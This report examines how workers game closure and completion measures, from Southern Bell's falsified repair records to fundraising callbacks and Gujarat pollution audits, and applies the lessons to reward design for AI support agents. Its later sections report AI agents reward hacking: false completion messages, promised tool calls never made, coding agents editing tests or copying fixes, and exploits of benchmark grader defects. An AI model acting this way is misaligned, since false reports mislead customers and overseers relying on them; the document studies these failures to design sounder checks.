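A worker can improve their closure rate by passing difficult tickets to somebody else or never recording them. In testimony that again includes no numbers, Blake describes technicians who kept customers' problems in their email inboxes until they had time to deal with them, so that no open ticket appeared on the system. Managers then underestimated the workload, and requests could get lost when a technician was ill.

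Researchers have studied the selection of easy cases more closely in employment services, where they call it cream skimming. Koning and Heinrich (2013) examined providers whose pay depended partly or wholly on results such as placing people in jobs. They found evidence of cream skimming and other gaming, but little effect on the programmes' outcomes.

Choosing easy cases is not necessarily harmful. To show harm in job training, a researcher has to show that the people an agency turned away would have gained more than those it accepted. The same applies to support tickets. A front-line worker who sends a corrupted database to a specialist may be helping the customer, and a researcher cannot tell from a high transfer rate alone whether workers are doing this or avoiding hard tickets. Comparing how long similar tickets take to resolve with and without the transfer would be more informative.

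### Southern Bell's repair records

The best-documented case is that of Southern Bell, a telephone company that served Florida. State rules required it to restore at least 95% of interrupted lines within 24 hours, measured each month in each exchange. The company had to credit the bills of customers who waited longer. It reported its own results, using times and codes that staff at its maintenance centres typed into a computer.

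Workers can dishonestly raise the percentage of repairs completed on time either by hiding late repairs or by adding repairs that appear to have been on time.

The evidence for hidden late repairs is mainly testimony. The Florida Office of the Public Counsel's *Petition to Initiate Investigation* (1991) drew on statements from three former employees. One of them, Frank Falsetti, swore that managers told technicians to enter an earlier repair time whenever the real one missed the deadline. Staff also recorded dead phone lines as only "affecting service", which removed them from the measure, or recorded that customers had asked for a later appointment when nobody had contacted them. From January 1983, employees at one Miami centre had to show each report to a manager before closing it. Falsetti kept a private log and found the next day that somebody had changed the times.

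Falsetti was disputing a demotion with the company, which is a reason for caution. But the other two witnesses described similar practices at other centres, and later reviews of the records found that staff had manipulated the same measure.

#### Adding repairs that were never needed

Counts exist for the second method, in which staff took complaints about lines that had tested as working, relabelled them as outages and recorded them as fixed within 24 hours. If a centre had 1,000 real outages in a month and repaired 60 of them late, for example, its on-time rate would be 94%. Adding 200 false outages, all recorded as repaired on time, would reduce the late share to 60 in 1,200 and raise the on-time rate to 95%. Staff wouldn't have to alter the record of any late repair, and the customers who waited would see nothing unusual.

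*Direct Testimony of Carl S. Vinson, Jr* (1993) presents an audit for the state regulator compiling the company's own internal reviews. The table covers complaints that tested as working and that staff then closed as outages.

| Centre | Date of review or records | Reports sampled | Wrongly recorded as outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Metro | January 1988 | 33 | 39% |
| North Dade | June 1988 | 25 | 84% |
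| Central Dade | July 1989 | 25 | 100% |
| North Dade | August 1990 | 50 | 78% |
| Miami Metro | October 1990 | 20 | 100% |
| Central Dade | December 1990 | 12 | 75% |

The reviewers sampled only a suspicious category of Southern Bell's repair records, so these percentages do not mean that most of the company's records were false. Some of the errors may also have been honest, since the coding rules were complicated. The evidence of intent is clearest at the North Dade centre in 1990. One employee had handled all but two of the suspicious reports there, on or around the last day of the month, when the centre could tell how many more it needed. That employee and an assistant manager admitted changing the records on the centre manager's orders.

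At Gainesville, somebody went further and invented the complaints. Of 50 reports from October 1990, 34 were fictitious and used consecutive entries from the local telephone directory. Reviewers eventually found 160 false reports. The company never found out who entered them, because the system accepted made-up employee numbers and did not record which terminal each report came from.

Staff could also remove a complaint from the measure by recording that an employee had raised it. In 1990, reviewers found errors in 83% of sampled employee reports at one centre and 76% at another, and noted that most looked like ordinary customer complaints. Vinson treated this only as an opportunity for abuse, because no documented case showed that anyone had done it deliberately.

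#### Why it lasted

The falsification was not hard to find once somebody compared the codes with the line tests. The reviewer at Central Dade in 1989 also identified the motive, which was to make late repairs a smaller share of the total. But the company carried out only 12 such reviews across Florida from 1986 to 1989, and management did little about the findings. Outsiders were slow as well. Maloy (1992), a former chief investigator for Florida's attorney general, reports in *Testimony of Mike Maloy* that Falsetti's allegations reached federal authorities in 1985 and the state regulator in December 1986. Maloy knew of no evidence that the regulator's staff had pursued them effectively.

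Maloy testified that the company constantly reminded staff that their pay and possible bonuses depended on meeting the regulator's standards, and that the priority was what the company reported. Vinson likewise blamed managers who tried to meet the target by any means. Saving money on credits does not seem to have been the main motive, since each was worth only about 30 cents a day. The company disciplined 112 employees but did not tell them exactly why.

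The falsification's effect on the published results is difficult to estimate. When the company later switched to computer-recorded closing times, its own analysis found that it missed the 95% requirement about 20% more often. Some of that increase was artificial, because the computer recorded a time later than the actual repair, which made some on-time repairs look late.

The people who typed in the repair times had a stake in the result, or worked for managers who did. An AI support agent is in the same position if its reward depends on a status that it sets itself. Southern Bell's records suggest that auditing only late tickets would miss false reports, because the false reports at North Dade and Gainesville appeared to have met the deadline.

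### Choosing when to report

Reports can mislead even when each one is true. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied agencies in a US government job-training programme. An agency could win extra funding if enough of its trainees had jobs on the day it formally ended their enrolment. The agency reported its own results and could end a trainee's enrolment on any day up to 90 days after the training finished.

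To report the highest employment rate, an agency would end a trainee's enrolment at once if the trainee had a job when the training ended. Otherwise, it would wait until the day the trainee found work, or until the 90th day if the trainee had not found work by then. Courty and Marschke compared the dates in the programme's data and found that agencies did this. According to their later chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), the choice of date raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, without any extra training or false statements.

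#### The end of the year

The awards also depended on passing a yearly threshold, which gave agencies a reason to move bad results from one year to the next. Suppose that an agency has reported *N* trainees so far, of whom *N*ₑ had jobs, and that the required rate is *S*. It also has some unemployed trainees whose results it has not yet reported. The number it can report this year without falling below the threshold is

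$$n_1 = \frac{N_e}{S} - N$$

Suppose the required rate is 60% and an agency has reported 100 trainees, 66 of them employed. Then *n*₁ is 10, so if the agency had 20 unemployed trainees waiting, it would report 10 now and hold back the rest. If 75 of the 100 had jobs, it could report all 20 and still meet the target. If only 55 had jobs, it would miss the target even if it reported none of the 20, so it should again report them all to avoid carrying them into the next year.

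Agencies followed this pattern too. Those comfortably above the threshold or well below it reported unemployed trainees sooner near the end of the year.

Courty and Marschke found signs that manipulating dates left trainees worse off. The programme raised earnings less in agencies that manipulated dates more. That comparison is not conclusive, because poorly run agencies might also manipulate more. But agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and training in June raised earnings less. Courty and Marschke concluded that managing the dates took time and effort away from training.

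A support team with a monthly target could do the same by closing easy tickets on the last day and leaving failures for the following month. An agent that earns a separate reward for each ticket has no such threshold. It could still benefit from timing if it controls when its work is graded, for example by closing the kettle ticket before the customer can check the bank account.

### Choosing and coaching the customers who give ratings

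Workers can game satisfaction scores too. Suppose that 80 of 100 customers are happy with a worker's help and 20 are not. If everyone answers a survey, the score is 80%. If the worker can choose who receives it, and sends it to all the happy customers but only five of the others, the score rises to 94% without anyone giving a false answer. A worker can also tell customers that anything below five stars counts as a failure, or ask for the rating before they have had time to test the fix.

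The help-desk, telephone and job-training data above do not measure either practice, so there is less reason to be confident about these practices than about pausing a clock or padding a repair record. Some evidence suggests that good ratings and wrongly closed requests can occur together. Philadelphia's Streets Department told 6abc's *Action News Investigation* that residents consistently rated it among the best providers of 311 services, but conceded in the same statement that it might have closed some requests in error. The statement does not show how the city chose whom to survey, or whether the residents with wrongly closed requests answered.

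An AI agent that writes its own messages can coach customers on how to rate it as easily as a person can, and it can choose whom to survey if the survey is one of its tools. Sending the survey automatically to a random sample would remove that choice, but the agent could still coach customers.

### Targets that improved real work

Targets can also make people do the job better, sometimes while they are gaming the measure. Courty and Marschke's chapter reviews two examples. After Chicago began holding its public schools accountable for test results in 1996–97, mathematics and reading achievement rose sharply. Teachers also placed more children in special education and spent less effort on science and social studies, which mattered less for the targets. At Jobcentre Plus, the British public employment service, team bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect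 on measures of quality.

Koning and Heinrich found a similar split. When providers moved from partly to fully performance-based pay, they placed more of the readily employable people in jobs, but those jobs did not last longer. The extra placements were presumably worth having, but an agency that looked only at placements would have overestimated what it was paying for.

When a measure improves, it can be hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose checking how closely a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after it starts to affect rewards. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Their data from a public organisation were consistent with this kind of gaming.

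A support team could apply the same idea by running state checks on random samples of tickets before and after it starts to reward closure. Suppose the agent first closes 600 of 1,000 tickets, of which 570 are real resolutions. After training, it closes 800, of which 640 are real. The closure rate alone would show a gain of 200 tickets. The checks would show that the agent resolves 70 more tickets, which is an improvement, but also that false closures have risen from 30 to 160 and the share of closures that are real has fallen from 95% to 80%.

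## How organisations check that reported work was done

Many support organisations check a worker's report that a ticket is finished by asking the customer, waiting to see whether the problem comes back, or having somebody else look. Published guidance and procedures describe these practices but don't measure how many false reports they prevent. Two field experiments measured the effect of checking, one among telephone fundraisers and the other among pollution auditors in India.

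### Before the ticket closes

Many ticketing systems have two final statuses, "resolved" and "closed". "Resolved" means only that the worker claims to have fixed the problem, and the customer may still have it. Under Microsoft's *How to Resolve and Close an Incident*, an incident (a ticket about something that has stopped working) counts as resolved once the worker has made the required change. The worker can close it after the affected user confirms that the problem is gone.

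The interval between marking a ticket resolved and closing it gives the customer a chance to object before the record becomes final. It also adds a step to each ticket, which some teams resent. A user of the ticketing software ServiceNow asked on its forum, in *How can we give ITIL users the right to close tickets?* (2019), how to remove that step for technicians who were already marking tickets resolved, saving them and then closing them. (ITIL is a widely used body of guidance on running IT services.) Closing a ticket was no longer a check in that organisation, because the same person had marked it resolved.

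According to ServiceNow's *Incident resolution and closure* (2023), a ticket can be marked "resolved" after only a temporary workaround, and escalation then stops. A worker with a deadline therefore has more reason to care about "resolved" than about "closed". An agent rewarded for "resolved" tickets would get its reward before the customer could respond.

#### Asking the customer

In its standard for support centres, HDI (2018) expects procedures to ensure that customers agree before a ticket is closed. Atkinson applies this even to a reboot that has fixed the same fault a hundred times, because the customer's word is the only evidence that it worked this time. GitLab, a software company, tells staff in *Providing Excellent Customer Service* to write a closure summary after the customer confirms the fix and before they mark the ticket solved.

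Customer confirmation catches failures that the customer can see, such as a printer that still doesn't print. It takes some of the customer's time, and staff have to chase people who don't reply. It would not catch the false refund message until the refund was due, so workers can exploit it by asking before the customer can tell whether the work was done. They can also ask "Is there anything else I can help with?" and record "no, thanks" as confirmation.

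Many customers never answer. Advisera's *Incident resolution and closure* describes the usual remedy, a line of small print in the notification saying that the ticket will close automatically after, say, 24 or 48 hours. The University of Southampton's system closes tickets five days after someone marks them resolved.

Automatic closure does not detect false reports. It limits the wait by treating silence as consent, much as Intercom does when it bills for an assumed resolution. A worker who has made a false report only has to wait for the ticket to close. With a 48-hour limit, a notice sent to an office on Friday evening could expire before anybody read it. All of these limits would also run out before the kettle customer's refund was due. A longer limit for refunds would add little burden, since the ticket needs no work while it waits.

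Southampton also changed its form to show who resolved a ticket instead of who closed it, because the system closes tickets. If a customer reopens the ticket, the system clears that name. This prevents the first worker from getting credit for a colleague's later fix, but it also removes the first worker's claim to have resolved the ticket from the field. A company that used such a field to measure an agent's false reports would miss the ones customers caught, so it should use the ticket's full history.

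### After the ticket closes

Organisations usually limit the time in which a customer can reopen a ticket. Virima's *Incident Policy* allows reopening if the fault recurs within one working day. A ServiceNow forum thread, *Incident Management lifecycle before auto-closure* (2017), recommends opening a follow-up ticket once the old one has closed automatically. HDI asks support centres to report how many tickets customers reopen because the service was not properly restored.

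Reopening a ticket exposes a failed fix if the customer notices in time and replies in the right place. When customers have a long time to reopen tickets, staff spend time on old ones that come back with unrelated questions. Shortening that period lowers the reopening rate without improving the work. A worker can also lower the rate by asking the customer to "open a new ticket so that we can track this properly", which hides the failure and gives the worker another ticket to close.

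Tracking repeat contact closes that loophole because it also counts new tickets and phone calls. The company has to recognise the same customer across channels and decide whether the new problem is really the old one. Without this tracking, the reported rate of first-contact resolution (the share of problems that staff solve in the first conversation) can be too high. Giva's *Why Your IT Help Desk Tickets Keep Getting Reopened* recommends subtracting the tickets that come back. Boise State University's *First Contact Resolution* reports 10,223 first-contact resolutions among 14,670 incidents from October 2023 to February 2024, or 69.7%, against a goal of 70%. If customers had come back with the same problem after one in twenty of those resolutions, the real rate would have been about 66%.

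The length of the tracking window also matters. An agent rewarded when nobody comes back within 48 hours could learn to promise long waits for everything, like the ten working days in the false refund message.

### Reviewing a sample

HDI also expects support centres to review conversations between staff and users and, at its highest level, to use the results when assessing staff performance. A reviewer who reads the conversation can catch a wrong answer or a skipped security question, but has to open the payment record as well to catch a false claim that a refund was issued. This extra check takes time, so a team with a fixed budget must choose between reviewing more conversations and reviewing each one more thoroughly. Workers can game a review by writing for its checklist, or by doing careful work only on tickets they expect a reviewer to see.

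The Consortium for Service Innovation, a membership body for support organisations, recommends judging workers on several measures at once and advises managers not to set goals for activities, such as writing articles for the team's knowledge base. Its *Technique 7.1* gives the example of staff who have a goal of ten articles a month and write them in the last few days, with contents like "fixed customer problem". Its *Practice 7* presents this as a lesson from members' experience, so the evidence is testimony rather than a measured effect.

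The Consortium for Service Innovation classes a measure as an activity if it is easy to take and easy to manipulate. The number of closures fits that description well. In the Consortium's *Technique 7.2*, managers compare the number of incidents a worker handles with the team average, but nobody has to reach a target.

The same guide describes two invented workers, Hector and Kim, who both link a knowledge article to most of their tickets. In a review of sampled articles, Hector scores 98% for quality and Kim scores 75.3%, with many duplicates among Kim's articles. The guide advises the manager to discuss how Kim solves problems, because telling Kim to fix the numbers would improve only the numbers. A reward designer can follow part of this advice by monitoring closure without rewarding it. But reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the conversation with Kim, because training adjusts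 the agent only through the score.

### Callbacks and the fundraising experiment

In a callback, someone contacts the customer after the work is supposedly done and asks about the result. Microsoft's *Process 4* recommends contacting the user directly, when possible, to verify that staff completed a request correctly. A callback made after the refund was due can catch the false refund message. A worker can try to defeat the callback by coaching the customer or recording a wrong phone number.

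The best evidence on callbacks comes from a company that raised money for charities by telephone. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses an experiment that the company ran in 1994. Its callers worked at 16 sites and earned a base salary plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before donations arrived, which took weeks or months, so a caller could earn money by reporting a pledge that nobody had made.

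Head office phoned a sample of the supposed donors within hours. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. It kept a separate record of donors who had changed their minds. Each week it deducted the bad pledges it had found from the caller's bonus and told the caller and the supervisor. It seldom went further, because an honest caller could have a bad pledge through bad luck. However, a caller with unusually many could eventually lose their job.

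Under that rule, a caller earned the same from a false pledge that head office caught as from no pledge, which is the tie in the first row of the earlier break-even table. A caller who cared only about the bonus would therefore gain on average from false pledges at any callback rate below 100%. The only deterrents were the risk of dismissal and the caller's own scruples.

#### What the company changed

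Each callback cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had cut the callback rate from 25% to 15% and then 10%. It now cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites and used the savings to check 25% of pledges at the other four. At those four sites, it told callers and supervisors about only some of the bad pledges it found, so that it seemed to be checking far less. Neither the callers nor the supervisors knew about the experiment.

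Callers first received weekly results under the new arrangement at the end of week 61, so they could not react until week 62. The table shows the bad pledges that head office found among 156 callers who had answered a survey.

| Site | Apparent callback rate | Suspicious pledges, week 61 | Suspicious pledges, week 62 | Changes of mind, week 61 | Changes of mind, week 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
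| A | 2% | 32 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| B | 5% | 41 | 54 | 24 | 28 |
| C | 10% | 17 | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| D | 0% | 81 | 124 | 40 | 27 |

At site D, where callers never heard about any bad pledges, suspicious pledges rose by about half while changes of mind fell by a third, a combination that bad luck would not explain. But site D's callers already had the most suspicious pledges per person in week 61, and the figures at site A fell even though callers there saw few results.

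In the data for whole sites, the effect was clearest when the apparent callback rate was zero. Suspicious pledges averaged about 2% of verified ones, and a zero rate raised that ratio by about 3 percentage points compared with a rate of 25%. The pattern among the low rates was less orderly. Across all sites, an apparent rate of 5% went with more suspicious pledges than a rate of 2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence against having no visible checks than for any particular callback rate.

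For individual callers, each suspicious pledge that the company didn't mention to them in week 61 was followed by 1.27 more in week 62. Some of this is because people who cheat one week tend to cheat the next. Nagin and colleagues isolated the effect of getting away with it by using the apparent callback rates, which the company had assigned to the four sites at random. They estimated that, over the whole experiment, each suspicious pledge the company didn't mention led to about 0.7 to 0.8 extra the following week.

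#### How the callers differed

Even at site D, the number of suspicious pledges rose in the second week for only 16 of the 39 surveyed callers. Across the later weeks, the median caller had almost none, while a caller at the 95th percentile had between 2.6 and 9.7 a week.

Callers who thought the company treated them well responded less when suspicious pledges went unreported. Each unreported pledge was followed by 0.89 more suspicious pledges among these callers and 1.60 more among the rest. Callers who would struggle to find another job responded more strongly than the others (1.31 against 0.73), although Nagin and colleagues had expected them to be more careful because they had more to lose. The researchers speculate that some of these callers had poor job prospects because they found it hard to resist short-term gains. These comparisons depend on survey answers, so they do not prove that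 better treatment would reduce cheating.

Callers at this company also spoke to each donor once and tended not to stay long in the job. Support workers who help the same colleagues every week may feel more obliged to be honest. How workers are paid also matters. In another call-centre experiment, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors, paying workers for their performance relative to each other made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues.

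### Letting somebody else close the ticket

Another safeguard is to stop workers from closing their own tickets. Under ITIL, the service desk is responsible for closing tickets, whichever team does the repair. According to Quintica Group's *ITIL Incident Closure* (2007), the desk also checks how staff categorised the ticket and surveys a set percentage of users. In ServiceNow, ordinary support staff can mark a ticket resolved, but only administrators can close it by hand, according to *Resolve and close an incident* (2026). In Micro Focus' *Incident Review and Closure (process SO 2.5)*, by contrast, the group that made the fix typically verifies it and closes the ticket, and contacts the user only if necessary.

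A second person can catch a false report only by looking at something other than the worker's account. *Support Process* (Das, 2025) describes a support firm where a team lead checks every ticket before closure. The checklist covers the resolution note, the knowledge article, the time entries and the client's confirmation. A worker who had fixed nothing could supply all of these except the confirmation. The check also delays every ticket and takes up a senior person's time, which gives a busy team lead a reason to approve tickets without reading them.

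The second person may also want the same result as the worker, as Southern Bell's managers apparently did.

### Who pays the checker

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no audit firm could serve one plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

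Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the usual system for one. To check the accuracy of that group's audits, they had independent engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' measurements, which they called a backcheck.

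Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% in the backchecks. They reported 73% of plants just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

The other group of plants followed new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The colleges backchecked a random 20% of readings without warning. They didn't have to worry about losing future business, because their own certification was for a different class of plant. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

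False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the new rules, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

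Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could collect a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and backchecks would be a weak incentive if a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. That comparison is weaker than the main one, because every auditor under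 the new rules got accuracy pay at the same time.

The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. A support team would have to make its own estimate, since the value of catching a false report depends on what the customer could lose.

The main lesson for support work is that adding a checker achieves little if the checker gains by approving the work. A team lead with a closure bonus has that conflict of interest, and so does a software vendor that bills for each resolution and supplies the model that classifies tickets as resolved. It would be safer to assign tickets to reviewers at random and have the reviewers paid by someone without a closure target. A second reviewer would recheck a sample, and the first reviewer's pay or assessment would depend on how well the two agreed. Reviewers must also have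 enough time to open the payment record during each review. Otherwise they will be in the same position as auditors whose fee did not cover the measurements.

### What carries over to a trained agent

The fundraising company checked a quarter of all pledges at its four test sites throughout the experiment. Callers responded only to the bad pledges they heard about, not to those that head office knew about privately. Similarly, if an audit finds that an agent in training sent a false refund message, but the finding goes only to a manager's dashboard, the detection chance *q* in the break-even formula is still zero.

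AI agents' work also needs an independent checker. An agent that can choose which of its tickets are reviewed has the same advantage that Gujarat's plants had when they chose their auditors. Developers can create the same problem by picking the grader that gives their agent the highest scores.

Much of the honesty in the fundraising experiment may not carry over to AI agents. Most callers at site D did not cheat more when checks seemed to stop, even though the bonus rewarded cheating. Nagin and colleagues explain this partly by conscience, which they model as a personal aversion to cheating that doesn't change with pay. An AI model may start out honest too, but reinforcement learning can change its policy, as it did in the booking experiment.

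People can also change their behaviour before anybody punishes them. Auditors in Gujarat knew about the backchecks in advance, and from the first season they reported more pollution, a year before their pay depended on accuracy. A policy normally learns from rewards it has already received, so a penalty has to come during training to have an effect. Telling an agent about audits might influence it, since Højmark and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed with what it had learned about its grader. But if false reports kept earning the full reward, training would counteract the warning. Withdrawing an agent is not closely equivalent to dismissing an employee, because the agent learns nothing from it. A complaint made after training helps only if the company uses it to train the next version.

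Callers had to work out that nobody seemed to be checking. Nagin and colleagues calculate that a caller who made four false pledges a week would have about a 25% chance of seeing none deducted even at a callback rate of 10%, so one week without deductions was weak evidence that checks had stopped. If three such callers had all seen no deductions and told each other, they would have had good reason to suspect it. Training pools this kind of evidence automatically, because it combines the rewards from thousands of attempts into one policy. Every copy of the agent then has whatever trick the policy has learned, whereas fewer than half of the callers at site D picked up the habit.

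Some kinds of checking are also easier when all copies of an agent share one policy. An audit of 200 tickets closed by a team of 50 people covers only about four per person, too few to judge anybody, but if one agent closed them, all 200 are evidence about the same policy, and retraining can correct every copy at once. However, the company can no longer spot a cheat by comparing its results with those of honest colleagues. Its auditors need to compare the agent with its previous version instead, and to look for false reports that cluster in certain kinds of ticket, such as refunds that failed after the customer had left the chat.

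## Designing rewards that check the work

An agent can earn a closure reward by changing a field it controls. The designs below make the reward depend on evidence from other sources, and each resembles a check that support organisations already use on their staff.

| Reward design | What earns the reward | Closest help-desk practice | Does it catch the false refund message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | The payment system shows the refund | A second person opens the payment record | Yes |
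| Delayed reward | The customer doesn't come back within a set time | Counting reopened tickets and repeat contact | Only if the window extends past the tenth working day |
| Customer confirmation | The customer agrees that the problem is fixed | Asking before closing the ticket | Not if the question comes before the refund is due |
| Sample audit | No auditor finds a fault | Quality reviews and callbacks | If the ticket is in the sample and the auditor opens the payment record |
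| Claim check | Records support the statements in the reply | Requiring evidence in the closure note | Yes, because the log shows an error |

### Checking the system itself

A state check on the kettle ticket would look for the £40 in the payment system and ignore the closing message. The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (2025) work this way. The agent earns the reward if the state of the customer's simulated phone shows that the fault, such as missing mobile data, is gone.

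The best evidence that such rewards improve real work comes from programming, where tests serve as the state check. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 2,699 software repairs and rewarded an attempt only if the repaired program passed its tests. On a separate set of repairs, the share solved rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with one coding-agent program, and by 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points with two others. In the first of these runs, the model also checked its own work more often, rereading a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%. Each program was used in only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

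A state check alone doesn't reward honesty. If the refund tool is down, the false message and the honest failure report both earn 0. The same was true for Feng and colleagues' puzzle models, whose honesty drifted. The grader also has to compare the message with the payment record and reward a contradicted claim less than an honest report. A program can make this comparison on every refund ticket, which brings the detection chance *q* close to 1, so the penalty doesn't need to be heavy. If an honest report earns 0.2, for example, a false claim that is caught can earn 0.

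#### When the tool or the grader is wrong

A false success message can mislead the grader as well as the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools that are supposed to change records in four agent benchmarks, and confirmed defects in seven of the tools. The clearest problem was in MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's electronic records. When an agent submits a change, the benchmark replies that the change was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The benchmark's designers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent has no way to detect it. The grader relies on the same message, so the benchmark's success rate measures whether the agent sent the right request.

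Bellibatlu and colleagues also found a disabled safeguard in tau2-bench. According to its description, a tool for adding mobile data refuses suspended lines, but it actually accepts them. On 1,120 test paths built around this defect, the grader rewarded every top-up of a suspended line and failed a corrected version of the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, but a model in training tries many other paths and could learn to use it.

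*MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar fault in SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow written procedures. In its patient-registration task, agents often entered details that contradicted the records they had just looked up. The simulated tool returned the correct stored result anyway, and the scorer checked only that result.

The grader for a refund agent should query the payment processor instead of reading the refund tool's reply. It should also check the amount and the account, since the processor would record £40 paid to the wrong customer as a successful payment.

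#### Shortcuts, and work passed to the customer

An agent can sometimes pass a working check without doing the intended task. Before adding safeguards, Du and colleagues observed coding agents looking through a project's history, which might contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded an existing fix in 1.9% of cases. The researchers also found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader wrongly applied the correct fix itself, so the agent's work did not affect the result.

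They responded by hiding the history, restricting network access and withholding the tests until grading. A support team can apply the same principle by preventing the agent from editing any record the grader reads. For example, if the grader checks a "refund status" field, only the payment system should be able to change it.

Du and colleagues also excluded attempts that ended in a technical failure, such as a crashed test environment, so that the model would not learn from them. These made up 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts. A support team should be more selective, because discarding every attempt in which the refund tool fails would remove the attempts from which the agent could learn to report a failure.

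An agent trained with a reward that correctly checks the final state can also learn to shift the work to someone else. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can make some repairs on the phone. The reward depended only on the outcome, and the model increasingly talked customers through repairs and used its own tools less. After about 60 training steps, most of its successes came from repairs by the customer, and it still struggled with tasks that required its own tools.

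Those customers' phones did work again, so this differs from a false completion report. But the model had settled on the easiest way to earn some reward, like a job-training agency that picks the easiest cases. Zou and colleagues kept the outcome reward but gave more credit to steps that made progress and less to failed or repeated tool calls. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.50, compared with 0.20 without the adjustment. A support team could watch for the same drift by tracking how many steps the agent asks customers to perform.

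#### Broken rules on successful tickets

A pass-or-fail check gives the same score to every route to the same result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loss of information as a general reason why models learn to raise a score without doing what the score's designers wanted.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much such a check can miss in customer service. They had GPT-5 search attempts at the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, for six kinds of fault, including misstated rules, invented data and claims about actions the agent had not taken. They counted an attempt as successful only if it passed the benchmark's check and had none of these faults.

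| Model | Retail, benchmark's check | Retail, with no faults | Airline, benchmark's check | Airline, with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of apparent successes had at least one fault. Some were false completion reports. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had agreed to, then never called the tool. The check can still pass if the expected final record doesn't include that action. The researchers reviewed all 131 faulty airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them as faulty.

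They also found flaws in the benchmark. Sometimes the simulated customer ended the conversation while agreeing to an action, so the agent could not carry it out, yet the attempt passed. In other cases, the database check penalised a legitimate alternative that another part of the grader accepted.

The 27% to 78% figure counts a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden refund. Severity matters even more for a figure in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which found violations in 48 of 58 conversations with a perfect tau2-bench score. In some of these, the agent did simple sums in its text when the rules required a calculator tool. If a reward penalised every violation equally, much of the penalty could fall on arithmetic like this.

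*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives a simple way to set the price of a violation:

$$r = u - \lambda v$$

Here *u* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, *v* is the number of tool calls that broke a rule, and λ is the penalty for each. At λ = 0.5, two forbidden calls cancel a success. The formula covers only actions, so a support team would have to add a separate term for false statements. The researchers used the score to select successful attempts without violations as training examples, rather than training on it directly.

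### Waiting to see whether the customer returns

With a delayed reward, the agent gets nothing until a set period has passed without the customer coming back about the same problem. The period for the kettle ticket should start on the tenth working day, when the refund is due. The company should set the period for each type of request, because an agent that could choose its own deadline could promise a later one.

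Stoianov and colleagues published repeat-contact rates for three periods from their test at T-Tech, and the results show how much the choice matters.

| Time since the conversation | Old scripted bot | New agent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 |

The new agent's advantage was largest at 48 hours and then shrank. Between 48 hours and five days, customers made contact again after another 10.9% of its conversations, compared with 8.6% for the old bot, possibly because the new agent more often told customers how long to wait. Under the company's rules, one status update can take 96 hours, and a customer who knows this has no reason to return after two days. The later contacts could also be about something else.

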